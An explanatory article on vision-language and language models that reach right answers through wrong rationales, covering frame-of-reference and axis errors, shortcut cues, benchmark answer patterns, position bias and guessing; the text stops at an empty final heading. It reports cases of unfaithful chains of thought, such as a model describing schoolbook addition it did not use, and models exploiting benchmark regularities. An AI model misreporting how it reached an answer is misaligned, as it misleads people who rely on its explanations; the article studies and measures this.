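# Right answers with wrong justifications in vision-language and language models, including errors of coordinate frame and axis

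## What counts as a wrong justification for a right answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. When asked about a photograph, it usually returns an answer and supporting text, which researchers call a rationale. The answer can be right even when the rationale is wrong about the scene, the geometry, or how the model arrived at the answer. Researchers have found such cases in questions about spatial layout, charts, medical images, puzzles, and mathematics.

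*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) contains a plain case. A photograph shows a lamp inside a red box and a pillow inside a blue box, and the question is which is closer to the camera. The model, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL that the researchers had trained with rewards for right answers, correctly chose the pillow. But according to its written reasoning, the lamp was closer.

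A rationale can come before the answer or after it. A chain of thought is a rationale that the model writes step by step before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. The model writes down Pythagoras's theorem, works out the third side as 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. In direct answering, the model answers without writing any reasoning first. Many experiments put the same questions to a model both ways to see what the written reasoning changes.

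### Four faults

"Wrong justification" covers several faults. Suppose a photograph shows a mug on a table, partly hiding a vase that stands behind it and slightly to its right. A model is asked which object is nearer the camera and correctly picks the mug.

| Fault | What is wrong with the rationale | Example, where the model answers "mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | It makes a false claim about the image or scene | "The mug stands at the front edge of the table, so it is nearer", when the mug stands in the middle |
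| Invalid | It contains a step that does not follow from what precedes it | "The mug is to the left of the vase, so it is nearer" |
| Inconsistent | It supports a different answer from the one the model gives | "The vase is nearer", and then the option "mug" |
| Unfaithful | It misreports what produced the answer | "The mug hides part of the vase, so it is nearer", when the model simply picked the object lower in the picture |

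Everything in the quoted sentence of the unfaithful example is true, but the sentence doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. "Lower in the picture means closer" is a shortcut that often yields the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. Models do use it. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, built scenes in which height in the picture did not predict depth, and four of seven small open models still named the lower shape on 85 to 96 percent of questions when they answered directly. A model that uses this shortcut could still write a correct sentence about the mug hiding the vase.

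A true and valid rationale can be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using stored approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

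A false rationale can also be the real cause of the answer. Suppose the model did misplace the mug at the table's edge, and picked it for that reason. Its rationale would then be ungrounded and faithful at once. Barez and colleagues allow for this. They want four things from a chain of thought: that its steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, that they disclose every critical cause, and that they are sound. They do not strictly require soundness, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. (They are not quite settled on the point, and go on to call all four properties jointly necessary.)

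Kancheti and colleagues observe that a chain can be consistent with its answer but misdescribe the picture, or be grounded in the picture but contradict its answer. When the answer to a spatial question is right, though, a rationale that supports a rival option is usually ungrounded as well, because its conclusion is false and is usually a claim about the scene. This is why the lamp-and-pillow rationale is both inconsistent and ungrounded. Many other ungrounded rationales do agree with their answers.

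Different papers use the word "faithful" for different things. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, call a step "visually unfaithful" when it misdescribes the image, which is the ungrounded fault. They apply the term only to perception steps, which report something visible, and not to reasoning steps, which work on facts already stated. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, call a chain causally unfaithful if one of its steps does not follow from the steps before it, which is invalidity; they treat missing steps separately. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, use "faithfulness" for agreement between reasoning and answer, and note that interpretability researchers mean something stronger by it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the stronger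 sense, in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and merely plausible if it convinces people. This sense is worth keeping because none of the other terms concerns the cause of the answer.

### Two routes from image to answer

Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how the model got from the image to the answer. Uppaal and colleagues distinguish two routes:

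- image and question → rationale → answer
- image and question → answer, with the rationale written alongside

Many evaluations assume that a model reaches its answer through its rationale. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for grading chains of thought, makes this assumption explicit in a causal model where the question influences the answer through the chain. A model's internal features can also lead directly to an answer, perhaps through a shortcut or habits of language, in which case the rationale is a justification after the fact.

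Changing the image while keeping the text fixed can show whether an answer comes from the rationale or straight from the image. An answer that comes from the rationale should stay the same, while one that comes straight from the image should change. Zhang ran this test on 151 photographs with questions about left and right, using mirror images, which reverse the correct answer. On a scale from 0 (the image has no effect on the answer) to 100 (the answer follows the image completely), seven open models averaged 69.6 when answering directly. The average fell to 3.4 when Zhang gave each model the mirrored photograph with the rationale it had written for the original, minus the concluding sentence. The rationales contained 125 false statements of left and right, and the image did not correct the answer in any of those cases.

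In these models, the written sentence largely determines the answer, and a false sentence usually leads to a wrong one. Zhang also looked at 2,502 questions about overlapping shapes that the models got wrong when they answered directly but right when they wrote first. In 9 percent of them, the last relation the models wrote was false even though the answer was right. With only two options, a model that writes a false relation can still reach the right answer by making a second mistake when it matches the relation to an option.

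Zhao and colleagues also found evidence for the direct route. They started a model's chain of thought with a false claim about which side of an object faced the camera. The model repeated the claim in its reasoning but still chose the correct option. They also suppressed the written reasoning of five open models on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations, and no model's accuracy changed by more than about 1.5 points. This second result shows only that the models can do about as well without written reasoning. They may still rely on it when they produce it.

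Whether a model answers from the image or from its written rationale depends on the model and perhaps on its settings, and a reader can't tell which from the rationale. Zhang took a correct rationale from each of six leading closed models and replaced the image it described. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon tended to follow the new image, even against their own rationale. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with their reasoning mode off, followed the rationale.

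### Three frames of reference

Spatial rationales have a further source of trouble. Words such as "left" and "behind" mean nothing definite until speaker and listener settle on a frame of reference, the viewpoint and directions that give those words their meaning. Picture a man who stands facing the camera, with a ball on the ground beside him, towards the left edge of the photograph. Three descriptions of the ball are all correct:

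- The ball is to the left of the man. This uses a viewer-centred frame, which the camera fixes.
- The ball is on the man's right, since his right hand is on the left side of the picture. This uses an object-centred frame, which a person or object in the scene fixes.
- The ball is to the west of the man, if the camera points north. This uses an absolute frame, which the surroundings fix.

Linguists often classify frames of reference as relative, intrinsic or absolute, using Stephen Levinson's terms. English speakers who do not specify a frame tend to mean the camera's view, according to *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a woman is looking at a ball and a car. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's own.

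Even the viewer-centred frame can leave front and back ambiguous. If a ball lies between a viewer and a plain box, then according to most descriptions of English the ball is "in front of" the box, as though the box faced the viewer. Hausa speakers tend to apply the viewer's forward direction to the box, so that "in front" means on the far side. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, tested speakers of German, American English, Mandarin and Tongan and found the two conventions about equally common across the samples. A rationale that specifies the camera's viewpoint therefore settles left and right for most readers, but not necessarily front and back.

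An answer may not show which frame of reference it was based on. Janzen, Haun and Levinson (2012), in *Tracking Down Abstract Linguistic Meaning*, showed people a sentence such as "the ball is in front of the man" and then a picture, and asked whether the two matched. Feedback led participants to use the man's own front in one block of trials and the viewer's perspective in the other. For some pictures the correct response was the same in both blocks, so it could not show how a participant had understood the sentence, but the researchers found the difference in brain scans.

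A mistake about frames can produce any of the four faults. Suppose the question asks which side of the man the ball is on from his own point of view, and the model correctly answers "right". A rationale that wrongly says he has his back to the camera is ungrounded. "The ball is west of him, so it is on his right" is invalid because it doesn't say which way he faces. A rationale that puts the ball on his left is inconsistent with the answer. A rationale that describes taking his viewpoint is unfaithful if the model didn't do so.

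### Why answer scores miss the faults

Most benchmarks check the chosen option against an answer key and ignore the rationale, so all four rationales about the mug earn the same mark. Adding more questions does not help, because it only gives a firmer estimate of how often the model is right. Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpatialChain* that a model can use ordinary knowledge of the world instead of the picture. For example, a model that has learned that cups are generally on tables can answer a question about a cup and a table without working out where either is.

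Accuracy was a poor guide to faithful reasoning in tests on mathematics and multi-step text questions by Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026). *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* mapped which earlier steps each step needs for support, then measured how much the model's predictions depended on those steps and how much on other parts of the chain. If D is the total dependence on earlier steps and D₁ is the part that the supporting steps do not account for, the unfaithful share is D₁/D. This share had a weak or inconsistent link with correct answers. The tasks had no images, so the result applies to spatial questions only by analogy, but it is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

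To grade rationales in bulk, researchers mostly use judge models, which assess another model's text. The faults a judge can find depend on what it is given. Kancheti and colleagues give one judge the question, the reasoning and the answer without the image, and ask only whether the answer follows from the reasoning. A second judge gets the image and marks each sentence as correct, incorrect or free of visual claims. Judges agree with people fairly well. In a test by Uppaal and colleagues on 300 samples, the best judge's ratings of grounding correlated at 0.69 with those of two human annotators, and Sousa and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Finding the exact fault is harder. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions with an illogical one. Three judges reported an error in 88 to 94 percent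 of the altered solutions but identified the right step in only 56 to 68 percent, and they also reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the unaltered ones. Unfaithfulness is a different problem, because the text does not show a judge what caused the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same argument about human judges, reasoning that people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation.

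## How a wrong frame or axis can still give the right option

A rationale about a scene can make many claims, such as where each object is, which way a person faces and which axis something rotates around, but the right option usually depends on much less. "Left or right?" depends on the sign of one number, and "which is nearer?" depends on a comparison of two distances. The answer stays right if an error doesn't change that sign or comparison. It can also be right because a second error cancels the first, because two different rotations of a symmetrical object look the same, because a shortcut leads to the right option, or because the model guesses correctly. In each case, changing the question can expose the error.

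Several examples below use the same floor plan. The camera is at (0, 0). The first coordinate, x, is the distance in metres to the camera's right, and the second, z, is the distance in front of it. A person stands at (0, 4), facing the camera, and a ball lies at (1, 4). The ball is on the person's left, because the left side of someone facing the camera is on the camera's right.

### Questions that do not depend on the frame

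With a box added at (−2, 2), the question is which object is nearer to the person. The answer is the ball, which is 1 m from him. The box is 2 m to one side of him and 2 m closer to the camera, so it is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 m, away.

Suppose the model's rationale has the person facing away from the camera, or swaps left and right, or treats x as depth and z as the sideways direction. The answer is still the ball, because distances stay the same under any rotation or reflection. But measuring from the wrong starting point can change the answer. The ball is about 4.1 m from the camera and the box about 2.8 m, so a model that measured from the camera would pick the box.

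Asking about a direction that differs between the frames, such as whether the ball is on the person's left or right, can expose a wrong frame. A model that takes him to be facing away will answer "right". Asking whether the ball is in front of him or behind him is a weaker test of whether the model has taken his viewpoint. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explains that following a person's line of sight is enough to judge what is in front of him, while judging his left and right takes a mental change of viewpoint if his differs from the observer's.

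The test also works only if the person isn't facing the same way as the camera. If he had his back to the camera, his left would be the camera's left, and a rationale in the camera's frame would give the right answer. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, was right on every question where the person's view was aligned with the camera's and on none where it wasn't. The model consistently used the camera's frame, which gave it an overall score of 50 percent, the same as it would be expected to get by guessing.

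The same thing can happen without pictures. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, gave models written descriptions of grids. One model, facing in the −y direction, correctly wrote that −x was to its right, and then concluded that smaller x values were to its left. If it had been facing +y, the usual "up" of a graph, that conclusion would have been true. In one set of questions the viewer always faced +y, and Sidhu and Hockenmaier suspect that this explains some of the better scores. (Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the basic navigation and location tasks, so this is not a limit on the best models.)

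A stricter test is to ask for the same relation in several frames and give credit only if every answer is right. *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used groups of three frames per scene, chosen so that at least two of the correct answers differed. The best model, GPT-5.6, got all three answers right in 5 of 48 groups, although it answered up to half of the benchmark's individual questions correctly.

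### Two errors that cancel

Go back to the ball at (1, 4) and the person facing the camera. Let f be +1 if he faces away from the camera and −1 if he faces it. The ball's distance to his right is then

f × (ball's x − person's x) = −1 × (1 − 0) = −1,

and the minus sign means that the ball is on his left.

Suppose the model's rationale describes him as facing away from the camera. Then f is +1, and the ball is on his right. The model then swaps left and right, which would be correct only for someone facing the camera, and answers "left". This answer is correct, even though the claim about his facing is ungrounded and the swap is invalid.

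Mirroring the photograph would not reveal the two errors. The ball moves to (−1, 4) and the correct answer becomes "right", but the model still reaches that answer by placing the ball on the person's left and then swapping left and right. Turning the person round in the original photograph helps only if the model still describes him as facing away. That description is now true, so the swap is the only error left, and the model answers "left" when the ball is on his right. If the model again gets the direction he faces wrong, the two errors cancel as before.

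A question about front and back is a more reliable test. Suppose the ball is moved to (1, 3), in front of the person and to his left. A rationale that wrongly has him facing away puts the ball behind him and to his right. If the model then also swaps left and right, it will correctly answer "left" but wrongly answer "behind". This happens because the false facing is a half turn, which reverses both directions, while the swap is a reflection, which reverses only one. If the second error were also a half turn, the two would cancel, and no question about the ball's direction would reveal them. The test would have to ask which way the person is facing.

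Differences between languages follow the same pattern. For objects with no front of their own, the English and Hausa conventions described earlier reverse front and back but assign left and right the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe a third convention, from Tamil, which matches English on front and back but reverses left and right. The answer to a left-right question therefore cannot show whether a rationale uses the English or Hausa convention, nor can the answer to a front-back question show whether it uses the English or Tamil one.

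It is unclear how often errors cancel in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for a similar pattern, called a restoration error, in which a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it later. This differs from a cancellation, where the later step is also wrong. The paper found restoration errors only on problems the model had probably seen in training.

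### Sign conventions and handedness

Models have many chances to make sign errors with coordinates, because axes point in different directions in different systems. On a graph, y increases upwards, but image rows usually count downwards from the top. The Python plotting library Matplotlib supports both conventions, with an "upper" setting that puts an image's first row at the top and a "lower" setting that puts it at the bottom. A model may have to handle two conventions at once. A prompt in *LeRF* (2026), a project on perspective-taking, defines an object's own frame with z pointing up, then gives positions in the image with y increasing downwards.

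Suppose a lamp is at image row 200 and a rug at row 800. A model that concludes the rug is higher because its y is larger has reversed the y-axis, since image rows are numbered from the top down. The error would show if the model were asked which object is higher, but it doesn't change how many rows separate them, which is 600 either way.

In three dimensions, coordinate systems also differ in handedness. If you curl the fingers of your right hand from the x-axis towards the y-axis, your thumb points along positive z in a right-handed system and negative z in a left-handed one. Handedness also sets the direction of a positive rotation, which is counter-clockwise in a right-handed system and clockwise in a left-handed one when viewed from the tip of the axis towards the origin.

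Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, for the robot software ROS, makes every coordinate frame right-handed but gives the robot's body and its camera different axes. The game engine Unity uses a left-handed frame. A question reproduced in *SpatialBrain* (2026) arranges its camera's axes in yet another way.

| Frame | Right | Up | Forward | Handedness | Effect of +90° about the vertical axis |
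|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Robotics, robot body | −y | +z | +x | Right | Turn left |
| Open Robotics, camera | +x | −y | +z | Right | Turn right |
| *SpatialBrain* question, camera | +x | +y | −z | Right | Turn left |
| Unity | +x | +y | +z | Left | Turn right |

Unity's frame is left-handed with y pointing up, and the Open Robotics camera frame is right-handed with y pointing down, but a rotation of +90° about y is a turn to the right in both. A rationale that describes Unity's frame as right-handed with y pointing down therefore contains two errors but still gives the correct turn. The same rationale would give the wrong answer to a question about which of two objects, at y = 1 and y = 2, is higher.

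A rationale can also confuse a robot's heading with a compass bearing and still reach the right answer. Open Robotics measures a heading counter-clockwise from east, while a compass bearing runs clockwise from north, so the bearing is 90° minus the heading, modulo 360°. The two are equal only for north-east (45°) and south-west (225°). A rationale that confuses them therefore gives the right direction for a robot facing north-east, but not for one facing north.

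A justification can be correct in a convention the reader doesn't expect. "The rug is lower because its y is larger" is correct for image rows, even if it looks wrong to someone used to graphs. To test for a sign error, a question has to fix the convention and then ask for the sign. The question in *SpatialBrain*, taken from the MMSI benchmark, defines +Y as up and −Z as forward and asks how the camera moved between two images. A reconstruction of the scene gives a displacement of (−0.083, +0.509, −1.060), which is mostly forward and partly up, so the correct option is "negative Z and positive Y". Another option is "positive Z and positive Y", which a model would choose if it took +Z to be forward. The model's direct answer was a different wrong option, "positive X and negative Y".

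### Symmetrical shapes

A flat letter E on clear plastic is visible from both sides. If the origin is at its centre, with x to the right and y up, a half turn about the vertical axis moves each point (x, y) to (−x, y). A half turn in the picture plane, about a line pointing at the viewer, moves it to (−x, −y). The two results differ only by a flip from top to bottom, which doesn't change the look of an E whose top and bottom arms match. Both turns therefore produce an E with its arms pointing left. If the question is which picture shows the E after a half turn about its vertical axis, a model can describe a turn in the picture plane and still choose correctly.

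Replacing the E with an F exposes the axis error. A half turn about the vertical axis points the F's arms left and keeps its long arm at the top. A half turn in the picture plane also points the arms left but moves the long arm to the bottom.

More generally, two rotations give the same picture if the shape has the symmetry that relates their results. Other letters fail to distinguish other pairs of axes:

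| Letter | Half turns that look the same |
|---|---|
| E | About the vertical axis, and in the picture plane |
| A | About the horizontal axis, and in the picture plane |
| N | About the vertical axis, and about the horizontal axis |
| H | All three, and no turn at all |
| F | None |

Even with an F, a half turn does not reveal an error in the direction of rotation, because 180° clockwise and 180° counter-clockwise give the same result. A quarter turn does reveal it, because the F's arms point down after a 90° clockwise turn in the picture plane and up after a 90° counter-clockwise turn.

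Solid objects need more markings to tell turns apart. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn about any axis through the centres of two opposite faces. Painting one corner helps but isn't enough, because quarter turns about two different axes can move that corner to the same place. If each face has a different colour, the turns all look different.

### Shortcuts and priors

A model can also name the wrong axis and get the right answer from something other than the geometry, such as a pattern in the benchmark's answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such patterns in the depth questions of CV-Bench, which ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. A model that always chose the books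 would score 94 percent on those 64 questions, whatever its rationale said about depth.

Brown and colleagues then measured how much a model could learn from such patterns. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers from four-fifths of a benchmark and tested it on the rest. Its score rose from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench and from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos. The test is deliberately harsh, because models do not normally train on a benchmark's own answers, but ordinary training data can contain the same patterns. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, with different scenes, raised its score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without.

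Models can also use shortcuts to answer questions about a person's viewpoint. In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 14.8 points on questions in the camera's frame but raised it by 1.12 points on questions in other frames. They think the camera's view interferes with questions in other frames because image captions used in training rarely specify a frame. The images may have helped on some of these questions and misled the model on others, but its score on them is not evidence that it worked out anyone's viewpoint from the picture.

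One way to expose a shortcut is to change the image so that the shortcut leads to the wrong option. For the CV-Bench pattern, that means using a photograph in which a bookcase is closer than the books. *3DSRBench* (2024) pairs images that have opposite answers to the same question, to counter regularities such as drivers sitting on the left of the car and people holding tools in their right hands. A model that answers "left" because drivers usually sit there will give the same answer when the driver is on the right. Mirroring a photograph is an easy way to make such a pair, although it also reverses any writing in the scene. Zhang used photographs without legible text for the mirror-image test described earlier, and found the same pattern in a larger set that included text.

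Another option is to keep the image and swap the objects in the question. "Is the mug to the left or right of the vase?" and "Is the vase to the left or right of the mug?" must have opposite answers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examined the errors that models from three families made on left-right and up-down questions. The answer stayed the same after the swap in 64 to 93 percent of these errors, depending on the model. A model that gives the same answer to both questions gets exactly one right, so each of these unchanged errors is paired with a right answer that came from the same fixed response. Someone who saw only the right answer would have no reason to doubt the rationale.

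Comparing the model's answer with its answer to a blank image is less informative. In the paper, 64.3 percent of the errors on CV-Bench matched the blank-image answer, but correct answers often matched it too. Matches were more common among errors than among correct answers only for left-right questions in two Qwen2.5-VL models. In the smaller model, 93.2 percent of errors matched, compared with 62.5 percent of correct answers.

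### Lucky guesses

With few options, a model whose reasoning has failed will often be right by chance. Bayes' rule shows how many right answers have unsound rationales behind them. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, a the chance that a sound rationale ends in the right answer, and g the chance that an unsound one does. Then

P(unsound, given a right answer) = (1 − s)g / [sa + (1 − s)g].

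As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 rationales are sound and 95 percent of those lead to the right answer, which makes 57 right answers. The other 40 are unsound, and in those cases the model guesses.

- With four options, 10 of the 40 guesses are right. Unsound rationales then lie behind 10 of 67 right answers, or about 15 percent.
- With two options, 20 of the guesses are right, and the share is 20 of 77, or about 26 percent.

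An unsound rationale can lead to the right answer more often than guessing would. If a model uses the camera's frame when it should use the person's, and half the people in the test have their backs to the camera, it will be right half the time even with four options. The share of right answers that have unsound rationales is then 26 percent again. If the model uses a shortcut that is right 94 percent of the time, like "choose the books", that share rises to about 40 percent. This is the same as the share of unsound rationales among all answers, so a right answer is almost no evidence that the rationale is sound.

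Asking the question again with the options in a different order exposes guesses. *MMBench* (2023) introduced a version of this called CircularEval, which shifts the options one place at a time and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses among four options passes once in 256 attempts. In the invented example, the share of right answers that have unsound rationales falls from 15 to about 0.3 percent, assuming each sound rationale still has an independent 95 percent chance of giving the right answer each time. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), CircularEval cut GPT-5's score on MMSI from 41.86 to 26.14 percent. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, but a model that understands a question can also get it wrong on one of several attempts.

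Reordering the options also catches a model that favours one position. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models for the number of blocks in an object and, in one version, always put the correct number third of five options. Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without seeing any images, by choosing the third option every time. Reordering does not catch a preference for an answer's content, because a model that always chooses "left" or "the books" will still choose it wherever it appears. Removing the options is a better check on whether a model can count the blocks. Open-weight models that saw the images scored 39 points lower on average when they had to give the number themselves.

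For comparison with the invented numbers, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions. The questions had no images, and the researchers left out multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error, or about 16 percent. That is close to the 15 percent above only by coincidence, and most of the errors did not matter to the answer. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that left the answer unchanged. (The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24, so the exact counts are open to dispute.)

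Only two of the 154 right answers lacked a valid supporting argument. In one, the question was whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude goes down and answered "down", which happens to be true of the frequency too. In the other, the model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right, but a question about the values themselves would have exposed the mistake.

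## Tests of left, right and rotation: which frame models use

Several groups of researchers have tested which frame of reference models use for questions about left and right, another person's view or a rotation. The tests show which frame models use by default. Most of them counted wrong answers, and none of the tests described here reports how often a model chose the right option but used the wrong frame or axis in its rationale. In two cases, the published scores also allow a rough estimate of how many right answers became wrong when the researchers turned or mirrored the picture. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do.

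### The frame a model assumes

Zhang and colleagues built a test called COMFORT to find out which frame a model assumes when a question doesn't specify one, and whether the model can switch frames when the question does. In the test's computer-generated scenes, a basketball circles an object that has a front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa, in 36 steps of 10 degrees. A person in the scene faces the right side of the picture. For each position, the researchers asked a question such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" in four versions. One version named no viewpoint, and the other three named the camera's, the person's and the car's.

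Accuracy alone would not show which frame a model was using. In the camera's frame, "left of the car" covers the left half of the ball's circle. In the person's frame, it covers the far half, because someone facing right has their left side away from the camera. The two frames give the same yes-or-no answer for about half of the positions, so a model that wrongly used the camera's frame would be right about half the time, as would a model that guessed.

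To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues looked at how the probability of "yes" changed as the ball moved round. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, because language models tend to favour "yes". Call this p. For a given frame, let r be 1 where the ball is within 90 degrees of exact left and 0 elsewhere. The error over n pictures is then

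√[(1/n) Σ(p − r)²].

A model that uses the camera's frame will have a low error when r follows the camera's left and a higher one when r follows the person's. The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent. For example, the probability that the ball is on the left should equal the probability that it is not on the right.

When the question specified no viewpoint, the nine models showed some preference for the English convention, the camera's view. They were poor at adopting another viewpoint when the question specified one, and their probabilities were often inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues also tested 109 languages and found that English conventions tended to override those of the language in the question, so a Hausa speaker could get an answer with front and back reversed.

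An experiment on newer vision-language models suggests why they use the camera's frame so easily. These models divide a picture into patches and give each one a code for its row and column. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports the effect of reversing the column codes in the part of the model that processes images, without changing the picture itself. Three models then gave the same answer as they gave for a mirrored photograph on 84 to 93 percent of the left-right questions in CV-Bench. Reversing the positions in the language part of the model changed almost nothing.

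Disruption caused some of the effect, since shifting the columns by half the picture's width also changed most answers. Even so, "left" in these models seems to depend heavily on where things are in the picture, that is, on the camera's frame.

### Questions about someone else's view

A model that always uses the camera's frame can do reasonably well on a test where the frames often agree. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlipSet, a test in which the camera's view is always a wrong answer. A photograph shows a card printed with a short string, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the other side of it. The model must say what the monkey sees on the card. For "81", the options are "18", which counts as correct; "81", the camera's view; "78", which looks similar to the correct answer; and "87", an unrelated choice. With 28 strings and 12 arrangements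 of the options, each model answered 336 questions.

The average results for 103 publicly available models were:

| Answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 8.96% |
| Camera's view | 75.88% |
| Similar-looking string | 8.29% |
| Unrelated string | 5.30% |
| No valid answer | 1.57% |

Guessing would score 25 percent, and 91.3 percent of the models scored lower, which means that they strongly preferred one particular wrong answer. (Wang and colleagues sometimes give the 75.88 percent as a share of errors, but the five shares add up to 100, so it is a share of all answers. The camera's view makes up about 83 percent of the errors.) Asking for a chain of thought did not help, and often made the preference stronger. In some of the written reasoning, the models argued for the camera's view.

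The researchers then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models were right 90.4 percent of the time about whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, but only 26.1 percent about what the string looks like after a half turn. They averaged 10.3 percent on the full question. A rationale could therefore be right that the monkey has a different view but wrong about what that view is.

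Wang and colleagues argue that models also fail to combine the two skills. They multiply a model's scores on the simpler tasks to predict its score on the full question. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100 percent and 50.5 percent on the simpler tasks, which gives a prediction of 50.5 percent, but it scored 33.9 percent on the full question. The prediction is only a rough guide, because a model that cannot turn the string and chooses the camera's view whenever it is unsure will fall short of it even if it has no separate difficulty combining skills.

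FlipSet's answer key may also have an axis error. The key uses a half turn in the plane of the card, which changes "81" to "18" and "pond" to "puod". The monkey would see this if the card lay flat between it and the camera. But the paper describes an upright card with the monkey facing its back, and moving behind an upright card is a half turn about the vertical axis. If the card were transparent, the monkey would see a mirror image, and "pond" would look something like "bnoq". If it were opaque, the monkey would see no writing, which is not one of the answer options.

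The two half turns give almost the same result for "81", as they did for the letter E, so choosing "18" would not show which axis a model used. The doubt about the answer key also makes the low scores harder to interpret, although it does not explain why models so often chose the camera's view.

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, compared the frames more directly. They showed models two photographs of a person's head, before and after a turn, and asked which way the person turned, in one version from the viewer's perspective and in the other from the person's own. For someone facing the camera, the two answers are opposites, so a model that uses the viewer's frame for both questions will get one of them wrong.

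The researchers tested 43 models on 51 tasks, including the head turns. They found that the models were strongly biased towards the viewer's frame and understood rotation poorly, while people averaged 91.2 percent. Some questions described the original layout in words, so the model didn't have to work it out from the picture. For example, a model might be told that a clamp is in front of a marker and asked which would look closer from the back. Models made mistakes on these questions too, so misreading pictures does not fully explain their trouble with viewpoints.

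### Working out a heading and then ignoring it

Written reasoning can show where a model changes frame. Sidhu and Hockenmaier tested this with their text-only grids. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), facing the +y direction, and is told to go right 2 and then forward 1. In a fixed frame, "right" always means +x and "forward" always means +y, so the robot ends at (2, 1). In a frame that turns with the robot, it turns to face +x, moves 2 and then moves 1 more in the same direction, ending at (3, 0).

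After the first instruction, the robot is at (2, 0) in either frame, so a one-step question cannot show whether a model used the right frame. Longer routes usually can. Most models did much worse when the frame turned with the robot. The table gives the share of routes for which a model wrote every direction correctly when given the coordinates.

| Model | Fixed frame | Frame that turns |
|---|---|---|
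| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Smaller models often mixed up the axes. One gave its heading as −y and placed +y to its right, when +y would be behind it. Larger models were more likely to work out the new heading correctly and then move as if they had never turned. GPT-4o, facing −x, correctly described a right turn as 90 degrees clockwise but gave the new heading as +x instead of +y. A right turn leads to +x only from the original heading. GPT-4o handled the same kind of turn correctly on shorter routes.

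Such a rationale is invalid in the terms used here, because it states one heading and then uses another. The answer could still be right if the mistake did not affect the final position. Sidhu and Hockenmaier scored the positions and directions but not the reasoning, so their results do not show how often this happened.

Models also confused front and back when they described one object relative to another. If the target was between the viewer and a reference object, many models put it "behind" that object. Sidhu and Hockenmaier count this as an error, which it is by the English convention, though it would be correct by the Hausa convention described earlier.

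After the researchers trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on examples with written reasoning, its score in the turning frame rose from 6 to 61 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which already scored 100 percent in that frame, still had trouble with a harder task that involved following a route, recognising two block structures and describing their relative positions. Its descriptions scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 means every spatial term was correct.

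### Naming the axis of a rotation

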